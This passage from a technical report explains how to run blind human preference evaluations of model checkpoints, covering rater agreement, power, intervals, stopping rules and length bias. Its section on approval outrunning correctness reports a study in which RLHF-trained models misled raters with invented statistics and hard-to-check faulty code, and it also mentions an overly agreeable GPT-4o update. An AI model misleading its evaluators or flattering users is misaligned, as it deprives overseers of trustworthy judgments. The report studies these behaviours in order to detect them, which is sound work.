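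The difference can't all be due to supervision. Summaries of a Reddit post can be judged by a clearer standard than open-ended conversation, and Bai and colleagues suspected that their 320 comparisons were unusually hard. Their labels were still useful despite the low agreement, since the models trained on them improved. Stiennon and colleagues found that dropping labelers with poor agreement did not make their reward model more accurate.

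Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The least accurate model was trained on the comparisons with the lowest agreement, and the most accurate on comparisons ranging from low to high agreement rather than only the highest. An evaluation set of only unanimous pairs would also be misleading, because it would leave out the close cases that users encounter.

### What disagreement means

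Researchers who treat disagreement as noise assume that one response is better and that raters sometimes fail to pick it. On this view, the team should choose accurate raters, collect several verdicts on each pair and report the majority verdict with an agreement statistic. The gain from combining three labelers supports this approach, at least for summaries judged by a shared standard.

Other researchers think much of the disagreement is real. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work that traces it to ambiguous texts, different interpretations and different values. It also cites PRISM, in which the preferences of 1,500 participants from 75 countries varied with the person and the context. If these researchers are right, a majority vote can hide a group that the new model serves badly, so the team should recruit raters who resemble the users and should report how the verdicts divide.

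Coyne argues that the right approach depends on the raters' role. If they stand in for the designers, as in the summarisation project, it makes sense to select them for agreement with the designers and treat disagreement as error. If they represent a population, there is no reason to expect high agreement, and removing people who disagree makes them less representative. Raters who judge facts should have relevant knowledge, and agreement among them is useful evidence.

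Ghafouri and colleagues add that some verdicts reflect no stable preference. They examined 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave identical responses clearly different scores, and classed 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning the content gave the person no real basis for an opinion. Averaging such verdicts reveals nothing about quality, and it would be a mistake to treat them as differences in values.

Removing inconsistent raters can change the results, however. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It isn't clear that the new verdicts were better, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent even without reading carefully. Teams that exclude inconsistent raters should therefore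 report the win rate with and without them.

Hidden repeats can help separate inconsistency from differences in taste. Suppose that one rater would choose response A with probability p each time, and another with probability q. If their verdicts are independent, then

average agreement with themselves − agreement with each other = (p − q)²

When two raters have the same chance of choosing a given response (p = q), they agree with each other as often as with themselves. So if raters repeat their own verdicts 80% of the time and agree with each other 78% of the time, almost all of the disagreement comes from individual raters being inconsistent. If they agree with each other only 65% of the time, the gap of 0.15 means their chances of choosing a given response typically differ by about 39 percentage points (√0.15 ≈ 0.39).

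The comparison works only if both figures come from the same pairs, shown in the same order. Raters who remember their first verdict will look more consistent than they are. A gap between the figures doesn't prove that people have different values. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each may apply that meaning consistently. Raters' written reasons can reveal this, and clearer instructions can fix it.

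Coyne recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and choosing a suitable method for each. In a pilot, experts could score accuracy independently, then settle their differences by checking sources. People who resemble the users could give the overall preference, and the team would not try to make them agree. If a medical assistant's new version wins 70% of comparisons among nurses and 45% among patients, the team should report both figures. It should decide before rating begins whether the new version needs to win with both groups.

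## How many judgments to collect and how to analyse them

If raters prefer the new model in 55 of 100 comparisons, the team has learned very little, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven in about 37% of such studies. The same 55% from 1,000 comparisons would be strong evidence that raters prefer the new model, because equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven in only about 0.2% of studies. Before rating begins, the team should therefore decide on the smallest improvement it cares about and plan enough judgments to detect it.

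### The sample size for a win rate

For this calculation, the team conventionally accepts a 5% total chance of declaring a difference in either direction when the models are equal. It also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, known as 80% power.

Suppose for now that there are no ties and every comparison is independent. If the models are equal, the win rate in n comparisons varies around 50% with a standard error of 0.5/√n, and the team declares a difference when the result is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true win rate is p, results vary around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% of them to pass the threshold, p has to lie 0.842 of these standard errors above it:

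p − 0.842 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

For a true win rate of 55%, the top of the fraction is about 1.399 and the bottom is 0.05, so n is about 783. For 60%, n is 194. Halving the margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons for 80% power | For 90% power |
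|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,904 | 6,563 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 70% | 47 | 62 |

The 783 comparisons must all be decisive, because a tie doesn't favour either model. If 29.4% of verdicts are ties, as in the Chatbot Arena data mentioned earlier, the team needs 783/0.706, or about 1,110 comparisons in total. Counting each tie as half a win leaves this total about the same, because it reduces the noise but also pulls a decisive win rate of 55% down to 53.5%.

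Choosing p is the hard part. Lee suggests estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In Lee's example, a win rate of 56% from 50 judgments means that about 731 judgments are needed for 90% power. But that pilot result is compatible with a true win rate from 42% to 70%, so 731 could be far off. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends calculating power for a range of possible effects. For a decision about scaling, the safest starting point is the smallest win rate that would justify the larger run.

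### Studies that were too small

Published human evaluations have often fallen well short of these numbers. Card and colleagues surveyed papers from EMNLP 2019, a major language processing conference, in which people scored outputs on Likert scales. Of the experiments, 69% used 100 items or fewer and only 18% used more than 200. For 34%, the paper didn't report how many ratings each item received. The most common design, with three workers and 100 items, was too small to detect a difference of less than about a fifth of the scale, given the variation between raters and items that they found in most of their datasets.

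*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports a median of 100 texts per human evaluation. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) estimates that a human evaluation of summarisation systems that differ by one or two points on an automatic measure has a statistical power of about 20% with 100 summaries and 50% with 500.

Small studies also exaggerate the improvements they find. Card and colleagues give the example of a system that 65% of people prefer. A study of 25 people has only about a 30% chance of detecting that preference. To reach significance, it needs at least 18 votes for the better system, or 72%, so every study of this size that correctly finds a significant preference overstates it.

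The problem has persisted as datasets have grown. Lee examined 34 pairs of models that each had at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena. In six pairs the win rate was within 10 percentage points of 50%, and those six needed a median of 506 votes for 90% power. The checks on 30 pairs of outputs described earlier in this report have 80% power only if the true win rate is at least about 75%.

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equally good. To support that claim, the team needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a limit chosen in advance. Aledhari and colleagues ran one on the eight models in their study that had similar scores. All 28 pairs passed with a limit of five percentage points, and 24 passed with a limit of three. For a win rate, the team could require the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between 45% and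 55%. If the models are equal, about 857 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of passing.

### Several verdicts on one prompt

Three raters' verdicts on the same pair of responses are not independent. If the new model wrote an unusually good answer to that prompt, all three raters will probably prefer it. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike verdicts on the same prompt are than verdicts on different prompts. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if raters always agree, and it is close to the kappa for verdicts recorded as "new" and "old".

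With m raters per prompt, the team multiplies the number of judgments by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With three raters per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, so the 783 comparisons increase to about 1,253 judgments on 418 prompts.

| Raters per prompt | Judgments needed to detect 55% | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 783 | 783 |
| 3 | 1,253 | 418 |
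| 5 | 1,723 | 345 |
| 10 | 2,898 | 290 |

Extra raters reduce the number of prompts needed only up to a point, because they average out differences between raters but not chance variation in which prompts the team sampled. However many raters it hires, the team needs at least 783 × 0.3, or about 235, prompts to reach 80% power for a 55% win rate.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same limit for models that answer each test question several times. In its example, two answers per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third compared with one answer, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

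One rater per prompt needs the fewest judgments, but prompts can be expensive too. If a new prompt costs c times as much as one judgment, the cheapest number of raters per prompt is about

√(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Suppose an expert has to write each prompt, at four times the cost of a judgment. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives √(4 × 0.7/0.3), or about three raters per prompt. If the prompts come from usage logs and cost almost nothing, one rater per prompt is cheapest, except on the prompts that raters must share to measure agreement.

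Recent studies appear to disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or on more ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated datasets with a fixed budget and found that as many as 100 responses per item could be worthwhile. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough for at least one measure on every dataset they tried, but almost always with more than ten ratings per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports that, in all 15 settings tested, spreading a fixed budget across more items beat concentrating it on fewer.

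Much of the disagreement comes from what each study was trying to measure. Homan and colleagues simulated two models that imitate human ratings, then tested which came closer to the human pool. When closeness meant matching the average rating or the full range of opinions, they needed many ratings per item to know what the target was. When they counted the items on which each model came closer, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of this line of research, likewise recommends more items for matching a majority vote and more raters for capturing the range of opinion.

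A win rate is an average over prompts, so a team that wants to know whether the new model is better overall should usually use more prompts. If it wants to know which prompts people disagree on, it needs ten or more raters for each prompt it examines.

### Several verdicts from one rater

Verdicts also cluster by rater. Someone who likes short answers will favour the terser model on most prompts, and adding prompts won't average out that preference. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to measure the effect of ignoring this clustering. In one of their datasets, the same raters had judged comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures and doubled on three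 others.

Suppose that raters' personal win rates for the new model have a standard deviation of eight points. With five raters, this variation alone gives the overall win rate a standard error of 8/√5, or 3.6 points, however many prompts they judge. The 783 comparisons alone would give a standard error of 1.8 points. The two combine to 4.0 points, which is too imprecise to detect a 55% win rate. Sharing the same work among 20 raters would reduce the total to 2.5 points.

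A panel of five may still be enough if they are the experts whose standards the model has to meet.

### From verdicts to an interval

A simple and sound analysis scores each prompt by averaging its verdicts, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The overall win rate is the average of the prompt scores, and its standard error is the standard deviation of those scores divided by the square root of the number of prompts. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the win rate.

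For 418 prompts with three raters each and a win rate of 55%, treating all 1,254 verdicts as independent would give an interval from 52.2% to 57.8%. With the within-prompt correlation of 0.3, the correct interval is 51.5% to 58.5%. Miller found a much larger difference on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where accounting for clustering tripled the standard error.

The analyst should calculate the margin of error from the actual spread of the scores, because the usual formula for yes-or-no results is wrong when there are ties. In the 150-prompt check at the start of this report, the win rate was 71%, counting each tie as half a win. The yes-or-no formula gives a margin of 7.3 points, but the spread of the scores gives 5.2, because a tie's score of 0.5 is never far from the average. Miller found the same mistake in the Llama 3 report, where it made some intervals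 too wide.

If raters gave each output its own score, the analyst should subtract the two scores on each prompt before averaging. Some prompts are hard for both models, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance by a third. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons.

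The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula. The software draws 418 prompts at random from the original 418, allowing repeats, keeps all the verdicts on each one, and calculates the win rate. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of these win rates form the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it is useful when the same raters judge many prompts, because the software can draw raters at random as well as prompts, as Pandita and colleagues did.

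A mixed model estimates all the sources of variation at once:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + prompt effect + rater effect

Here P is the chance that a particular rater prefers the new model on a particular prompt, and a is 0 if the models are equal for a typical rater and prompt. The analyst can add other terms, such as the difference in response length. Mixed models handle incomplete designs well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that simple tests on averaged data are not robust when datasets are small.

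Five raters are too few for a mixed model to estimate how much raters vary in general. The model's result also describes a typical prompt rather than the average over prompts. If prompt effects have a standard deviation of 1, a = 0.4 means a 60% win rate on a typical prompt but only about 58.5% overall, so the team should report the overall figure too.

Card and colleagues suggest calculating power by simulation, using the planned analysis. The team assumes a win rate and some variation between prompts and raters, generates thousands of artificial datasets, analyses each one, and counts how often the analysis detects the difference. This takes minutes on a laptop and handles designs that the simple formula can't. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) extends sample-size planning to studies that add a language model's scores to human ones.

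### One scale for several checkpoints

With several checkpoints, the team can put all the results on one scale. The Bradley-Terry formula, which links reward scores to human choices, also works for whole models. Each checkpoint gets one score, and software finds the scores that make the observed verdicts most likely. Elo scores express the same thing in different units:

Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

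A win rate of 55% corresponds to an Elo difference of 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), or about 35 points. A win rate of 60% corresponds to about 70 points, and 70% to about 147. Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful, so the team can set the starting model's score to zero.

The team should fit the scores to all the comparisons at once, because checkpoints don't change and the order of the comparisons shouldn't matter. In chess, Elo scores do depend on the order of the games, because organisers update them after every game to account for players improving or declining.

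The fit assumes that preferences add up, but they may not. If each of two successive checkpoints beats the previous model 55% of the time, the fit puts the second checkpoint 70 points above the starting model and predicts that it will win about 60% of comparisons between them. If direct comparisons split evenly, the team should report that result instead of the prediction.

The rule for ties affects Elo scores even more than win rates, so an Elo score reported without that rule is hard to interpret. In the 150-prompt check, the trained model is 156 Elo points ahead if ties count as half a win and 307 points ahead if ties are discarded.

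To get an interval for the difference between two checkpoints, the analyst redraws the prompts as before, refits the scores each time, and records the difference. Separate intervals for the two scores can overlap even when the difference is clear. The order of the models becomes reliable sooner than the size of the gaps between their scores. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, a ranking of five systems stabilised with about 200 raters, but the intervals around the scores were still about 17 points wide on average.

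### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a team tests its result after every 100 comparisons, up to 500, and stops as soon as the difference is significant. If the models are equal, it will declare a difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%, because each of the five tests can produce a false positive. Adding raters after a disappointing result also raises the false positive rate, and *PowerGraph* (2022) lists it among questionable research practices.

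The team can still look at the results early if it sets a stricter threshold for stopping at that point. The O'Brien-Fleming rule, from clinical trials, suits a study with a single interim look. Halfway through the 783 comparisons, the team stops only if the win rate is above 57.1% or below 42.9%. Otherwise it continues to the end, where the threshold is 53.5%, almost exactly what it would have been without the early look.

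Other methods let the team check the results after every comparison. One of them works like a series of bets. The team starts with one imaginary dollar, multiplies its total by 1.1 when the new model wins and by 0.9 when it loses, and leaves it unchanged after a tie. If the models are equal, the bets are fair, and the chance that the total ever reaches $40 is at most 1 in 40. A second series bets on the old model, to test whether it is the better one. The false-alarm rate for the two series together is at most 5%.

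If the new model's true win rate is 55%, the total takes an average of roughly 740 comparisons to reach $40, which is close to the fixed sample of 783. A larger improvement would end the study much sooner, but an unlucky run could last far longer. The method therefore saves comparisons mainly when the improvement is larger than the team expected.

The bets have to be independent, so a team with several raters per prompt should bet once on each prompt's average score. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) does the same for groups of related test items. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) applies methods of this kind to leaderboards, and *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (2026) to finding the best few models. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that the repeated checks take some extra computation, which the savings often outweigh. In a blinded study, a script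 or the key holder should apply the stopping rule so that nobody else sees the running total.

### Changing the question

The rater form in this report asks for an overall preference, then asks about instructions, accuracy and tone. If the overall result is disappointing, the team may be tempted to present accuracy as the main result. If the two models are equally good and the four questions are unrelated, there is about a 19% chance that at least one question shows a significant difference. The actual chance would be lower because answers to the four questions tend to agree, but choosing the tie rule, which raters to exclude and how to group prompts gives the team more ways to find a significant difference.

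Card and colleagues recommend writing an analysis plan before collecting any human ratings. For a pilot, one page is enough. It should list the main question, the rule for handling ties, the smallest improvement that would matter, the numbers of prompts and raters, the reasons for excluding a rating, the method for calculating the interval and the stopping rule. The team should save a dated copy where nobody can alter it. The team can still explore other questions afterwards if it labels those findings as exploratory and tests any important one on new data.

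### Picking the best checkpoint

Suppose that ten checkpoints are all exactly as good as the starting model, and raters compare each one with that model on a separate set of 200 prompts. The highest of the ten win rates will average about 55.4% by luck alone, and there is a 22% chance that at least one checkpoint looks significantly better. A team that reports only the checkpoint with the highest win rate will therefore tend to overstate that checkpoint's quality, even if it really is an improvement.

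The team could make the test stricter by dividing the 5% error rate by ten, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Detecting a 55% win rate would then take 1,329 comparisons per checkpoint, up from 783, and more than 13,000 in total. The team would need far fewer if it used the first 2,000 comparisons only to choose a winner and then tested that checkpoint on a fresh sample of 783, for a total of 2,783. The first round may not pick the best checkpoint, but luck in that round can't inflate the second result.

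The fresh sample needs new prompts as well as new verdicts, since the winner may have been lucky in the prompts it received. The team can use the 200 prompts it left unopened for the final candidate. One verdict on each prompt gives 80% power to detect a win rate of about 60%, and three verdicts on each lower the detectable rate to about 57% if the within-prompt correlation is 0.3.

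## Errors that blind raters still make

Blinding stops raters from favouring a model because they know what it is, but they can still favour an answer because it is long, neatly formatted or confidently worded. Preference-based training makes this worse because the model learns to produce more of whatever pleased the labelers, and the same qualities will probably please the blind raters too.

### Length and formatting

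In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 responses in PRISM, where participants scored up to four responses to the same prompt from 1 to 100. After adjusting for the model and the position on the screen, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with 1.93 more points, and in refusal language with 2.14 fewer. Relevance to the prompt, which raters presumably should reward, was associated with 3.69 more points.

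When participants compared two samples from the same model later in a conversation, the length effect was only 1.84 points. Comparing two checkpoints is more like this case, although checkpoints can differ in length more than two samples do. PRISM's ratings date from 2023, and its responses were short, with a median of 57 words. People may react differently to the much longer answers that models write now.

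Stiennon and colleagues measured how much of an apparent training gain came from length. They limited summaries to fewer than 48 tokens, but their feedback-trained models learned to write longer ones within that limit. Length explained about a third of the preference gap between the feedback-trained and supervised models with 6.7 billion parameters. With length controlled for, labelers still preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than without the control.

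These are correlations, and the longer responses may have been better. Yang and colleagues came closer to a causal test in a follow-up to their study of legal work. In 99.3% of their original pairs, the output intended to be better was also the longer one. They kept that output and had the same model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than it by the original difference in length. If the better output had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 700, for example, the new version had about 1,300. Twelve lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. They had preferred the better output 70.3% of the time before the change, but only 43.7% afterwards.

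The longer version may also have contained more useful analysis, so bias may not explain the whole drop. But the drop still weakens this study's earlier result in favour of pairwise choices over rubrics, because lawyers who tended to pick the longer output would have recovered much of the intended order.

The strength of raters' bias toward longer responses varies with the setting. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 106 raters gave longer responses higher ratings, more so when they read the responses than when they listened to them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest length bias, and found that sentiment and politeness each had little influence on their own. A team therefore has to estimate the bias in its own data instead of using a correction based on someone else's.

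### Confident tone and agreement with the user

Hosking and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. Bai and colleagues saw a related failure in their preference model, which was trained on crowdworkers' choices. In its three most confident mistakes on one test, the model preferred a misleading response that sounded thorough to one that admitted ignorance. One of the misleading responses explained how Americans elect a president but gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win. Researchers had written the alternative, "I don't know", by hand, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data, and the crowdworkers themselves might have chosen differently.

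Chen and colleagues also cite work by Sharma and colleagues showing that people prefer responses that agree with the user. Models can learn to exploit this preference, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too agreeable. A rater judging someone else's conversation has less reason to feel flattered, but may still count agreement as good service. Raters who talk to the models themselves are more exposed to flattery.

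A team can measure how much raters favour responses that agree with the user by changing only the user's stated opinion. Suppose a prompt asks whether a company should allow remote work, and one response argues for it and the other against. Half the raters see a version in which the user favours remote work, and half see one in which the user opposes it. If the response in favour wins 65% of the time in the first version and 45% in the second, the response that agrees with the user wins 65% and 55% of the time, an average of 60%. If agreement had no effect, the average would be 50%. The team can test tone in the same way, by removing the hedges from a response without changing the facts and showing each version to different raters.

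### Claims nobody checked

Some crowdworkers preferred responses with broken web addresses, even though they could have found the problem with one click. Bai and colleagues describe such addresses as among the simplest lies to expose.

Citations can have the same effect. *Search Arena* (2025) studied votes on models that search the web before answering. In a Bradley-Terry regression, where a larger coefficient means a stronger link with winning, citations that supported the claim next to them had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant citations had a coefficient of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim were not significantly linked with winning or losing.

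Researchers seem to be more careful raters. In *SciArena* (2025), where scientists compare answers to questions about the literature, raters favoured citations that supported the text. Length mattered less, with a coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.33 in Search Arena and 0.25 in Chatbot Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of citations lowered a response's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while citing a wider range of sources raised it by 1.8 points.

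The SciArena raters had both expertise and access to the cited sources, so it isn't clear which of the two helped. They also chose to take part in a project about scientific literature, and contractors given the same links may not open them.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

Researchers need tasks with known answers to test whether training makes errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students with programming experience for the code. These raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

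Raters had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Raters could look up parts of the passage but couldn't read it all. For programs, they could write and run their own tests.

Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed. The last column below covers only questions that both models got wrong.

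| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

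The raters' error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. They used the full three minutes for questions from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness does not explain the errors. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, which means the result was not caused by a few gullible people.

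The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In one argument, it made up statistics that a rater then cited as a reason for agreeing. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which were few and simple. One program passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model improved at the task and misled raters far less often.

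In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the original study's code and found serious problems with the training. The reward model for the questions was not given the passage, so it could reward persuasive arguments but could not identify correct ones. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

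They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full passage to both this model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the original result also depended on other details of the set-up.

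Wen and colleagues reply that they limited the evaluators' information deliberately, because people who evaluate models often can't check everything. Chandna and colleagues answer that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentioned these limits and presented its training as standard practice. They accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

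That criticism seems right about the training. The experiment is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, and nobody has repeated the human evaluation with the corrected set-up. But the criticism doesn't affect how people judged the outputs. A faulty training run produced a model that was no more accurate, and blind raters approved of it more. A team that had the same bug and looked only at approval would have concluded that its training was working.

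### Adjusting a win rate for length

Suppose a team has raters compare a new model with its starting model on 600 prompts, with one verdict per prompt and no ties. The new model wins 336 times, or 56%, with a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 60%. The team then sorts the pairs of responses by length.

| New model's response | Pairs | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% longer | 300 | 186 | 62% |
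| Within 10% | 200 | 102 | 51% |
| More than 10% shorter | 100 | 48 | 48% |

Among pairs of similar length, the lead almost disappears. But the interval for those 200 pairs is 44% to 58%, which includes both no improvement and the original 56%. Matching by length discards two thirds of the data here, so a team planning to use it needs a larger sample from the start.

A regression uses all the pairs. Stiennon and colleagues used a version of this one:

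log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log(new length / old length)

P is the chance that the new model wins. If both responses have the same length, the last term is zero, so a alone determines the length-adjusted win rate. Suppose the new responses average 1.5 times the old length in the first group, the same length in the second and 0.8 times in the third. Fitting the formula to the table gives a = 0.08 and b = 0.98. The adjusted win rate is 1/(1 + exp(−0.08)), or 52%, with an interval from about 47% to 57%. With this value of b, a response twice as long as an otherwise equal one would win about 66% of the time.

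The analyst can add terms for differences in the number of headings, list items or citations, but each new term needs more data, and the model has to be roughly right. This model assumes that a bigger difference in length has a bigger effect. The size of the difference hardly mattered in the lawyers' original comparisons, where the better output won 64.0% of the time when the difference was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest.

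Neither method works if the new model's responses are nearly always longer, because there are then almost no pairs from which to learn what happens at equal length. Yang and colleagues' approach of reversing the difference is more useful in that case. They assumed that length added the same amount to the better output's win rate before the reversal as it subtracted afterwards. Averaging the two win rates then cancels it:

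(70.3% + 43.7%) / 2 = 57.0%

On this assumption, about two thirds of the better output's original lead over 50% was associated with length, though the share not associated with length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

### Whether the adjustment removes real quality

An answer can be longer because it contains something the reader needs. If training taught the model to include a step it used to omit, the extra words are part of the improvement, and adjusting for length will understate that improvement.

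In Stiennon and colleagues' data on news articles, labelers scored the first three sentences of an article at 6.23 out of 7 and the human-written summary at 5.54, but the three sentences were about 50% longer. The researchers estimated that at equal length the three sentences would score 5.68, which removes four fifths of the lead. They then read 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred the three sentences, and in 13 of them the human-written summary had left out a key point. Labelers therefore had a sensible reason for much of the preference that the length adjustment removed.

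Hou and colleagues tried to separate content from length by measuring how much of each response had no counterpart in the other. In SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in this unique content raised the chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points, and length had no significant effect once unique content was accounted for. The expert raters in SciArena therefore seem to have valued the extra content rather than length itself. Length did have a large effect in a second dataset of only 169 expert comparisons, so the finding may not hold everywhere.

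People also differ in how much text they want. Chen and colleagues found that participants who asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their ratings, even in later conversations. Applying the same length correction to every rater would not account for this difference.

The adjusted figure is best read as a narrower measure of whether people would prefer the new model if it wrote no more than the old one. The team should report it beside the raw win rate and decide beforehand which of them the gate uses. If the two differ a lot, the team can test the effect of length more directly by telling the starting model to write longer, more detailed answers and comparing those with the new model's. If the new model no longer wins, a sentence in the system prompt would have achieved as much as the training. If it still wins, length alone doesn't explain its lead.

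### Helping raters find errors

Asking raters about accuracy separately makes them consider it and can reveal a trade-off that the overall preference hides. In one comparison from the summarisation project, the first summary misstated what the writer had said, and the second was accurate but missed the point of the post. Four labelers chose the first and three the second. However, a separate question doesn't give raters any new information. Chen and colleagues found that people also perceived longer responses as more factual, so an accuracy score from someone who hasn't checked anything may be another measure of length.

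Sources and tools help only if raters have time to use them. Wen and colleagues' raters had the passage and could run the code, but in a pilot they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, compared with 34 in the benchmark. More time would probably have helped, since the correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Giving every pair that much attention is too expensive, but a team could pick 40 pairs at random and have someone check every factual claim in them.

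Experts know more, but they still have preferences about presentation, as the lawyers' choices showed. They are most useful when the team asks them to look for errors rather than to say which response they like. Automatic detectors are not yet an easy substitute. Wen and colleagues tried one that had identified a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, and on their own model's errors it did little better than guessing. (Language models used as judges share several of the raters' biases, including the one towards length.)

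### Seeding items with known answers

The most direct way to learn how often raters miss errors is to include items whose answers the team already knows. These items should look like all the others and each contain a mistake that a careful rater could find, such as a wrong date in a fluent answer or a program that fails on unusual input. They are harder than attention checks, which anyone who reads the page will pass.

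A team that tests its raters on mistakes it wrote itself, or only on mistakes from the starting model, may conclude that the raters are reliable when they are only good at catching the old kind of error. A better method is to give the starting model and the trained model questions with checkable answers, then compare how often raters approve each model's wrong outputs.

The reason for doing this is clear from how approval adds up:

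approval = share correct × approval of correct outputs + share wrong × approval of wrong outputs

Suppose the starting model and the new model are each right half the time, and raters approve 80% of correct outputs from either. If raters also approve 30% of the starting model's wrong outputs, they approve 55% of its outputs overall (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3). If they approve 48% of the new model's wrong outputs, close to the figure in the programming experiment, its overall approval is 64%, nine points higher with no gain in accuracy.

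With 50 wrong outputs from each model, the margin of error on that 18-point difference would be about 19 points, so the team needs closer to 100 from each. It should mix the seeded items in with the ordinary ones, so that raters don't start looking for planted errors and become more careful than usual, and leave them out of the main win rate. Seeded items can only cover questions with a definite answer, and raters who catch wrong dates and broken programs may still miss bad advice.

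## How blind human scores compare with automated metrics

A human judgment costs over a hundred times as much as one from a language model, so most teams collect far more automatic scores than human ones. How far they can trust the automatic scores depends on how good the tested models are, which quality the team wants to measure, and whether the scores have to be right about each pair of outputs or only about which model is better overall.

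### Word overlap

Before language models could act as judges, researchers usually scored a summary by comparing it with one that a person had written. ROUGE, the best-known measure, counts the words and word sequences the two share. Stiennon and colleagues tested how often ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary their labelers preferred. It did so about 57% of the time when both summaries came from supervised models, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both came from a model trained on human feedback.

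Some of this fall would affect any metric. Suppose a metric measures quality with some random error. If d is the typical difference in quality between two outputs, e is the typical error in measuring that difference, and both follow bell curves, then

share of pairs the metric gets right = 1/2 + arctan(d/e)/π

When d and e are equal, the metric ranks about 75% of pairs correctly. If training makes the outputs more alike and halves d, it ranks only about 65% correctly.

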